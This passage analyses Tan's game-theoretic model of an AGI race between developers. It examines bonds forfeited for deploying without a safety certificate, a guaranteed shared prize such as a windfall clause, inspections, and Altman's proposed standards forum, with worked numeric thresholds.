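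Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks that smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters the world could survive. His formula also understates how well the rule could work. It multiplies M by 1 − π, as if the developer lost the money only when its system was unsafe, but under his rule it loses the money whenever it deploys without a certificate. If the loss is certain, an M of 4 is enough in the example, rather than the 10 he says is required.

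Overconfident developers are also deterred more by a certain loss of money than by a risk of losing it. Suppose D is 10 and M is 20, and a developer gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. Under Tan's formula, the developer expects to lose only a tenth of its money and would go first however little the system was worth. If it was certain to lose all the money, it would go first only if the system was worth more than 18.9. The rule depends on who issues the certificates, because a certifier chosen by the developer could share its confidence. It also needs a regulator that the developer cannot escape by moving abroad.

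Tan's other remedy is to give the loser a guaranteed share of the gains. He cites a proposal for a "windfall clause", which would redistribute the profits from AGI. For developers to wait until deployment is worthwhile for both of them, the follower's share must be at least

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

This comes to 40% in the example with D at 5. The required share rises towards one half as D grows.

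Even an equal split does not remove the saviour premium. If D is 10 and a developer gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%, it will want to go first however small the prize, because it wants to prevent a catastrophe as well as win. Sharing the gains can reassure a developer that is afraid of losing, but one that doubts its rival's system is safe needs evidence about that system or a certificate it trusts.

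Tan argues that inspections should accompany both remedies. Early in a race, proof that a rival is far from AGI gives the leader time for safety work. Near the end, proof that the rival is close may cause a rush to deploy. Sharing the gains could help prevent that rush.

Altman has proposed something similar to a shared prize. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his plan for a body that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. A country that followed the rules would have to trust the United States to keep sharing after the United States no longer needed anyone's cooperation. If developers thought they had only an even chance of receiving a promised 40% share, they would value it at 20%, and the preemption threshold in the first example would fall from 8.33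 to 2.78.
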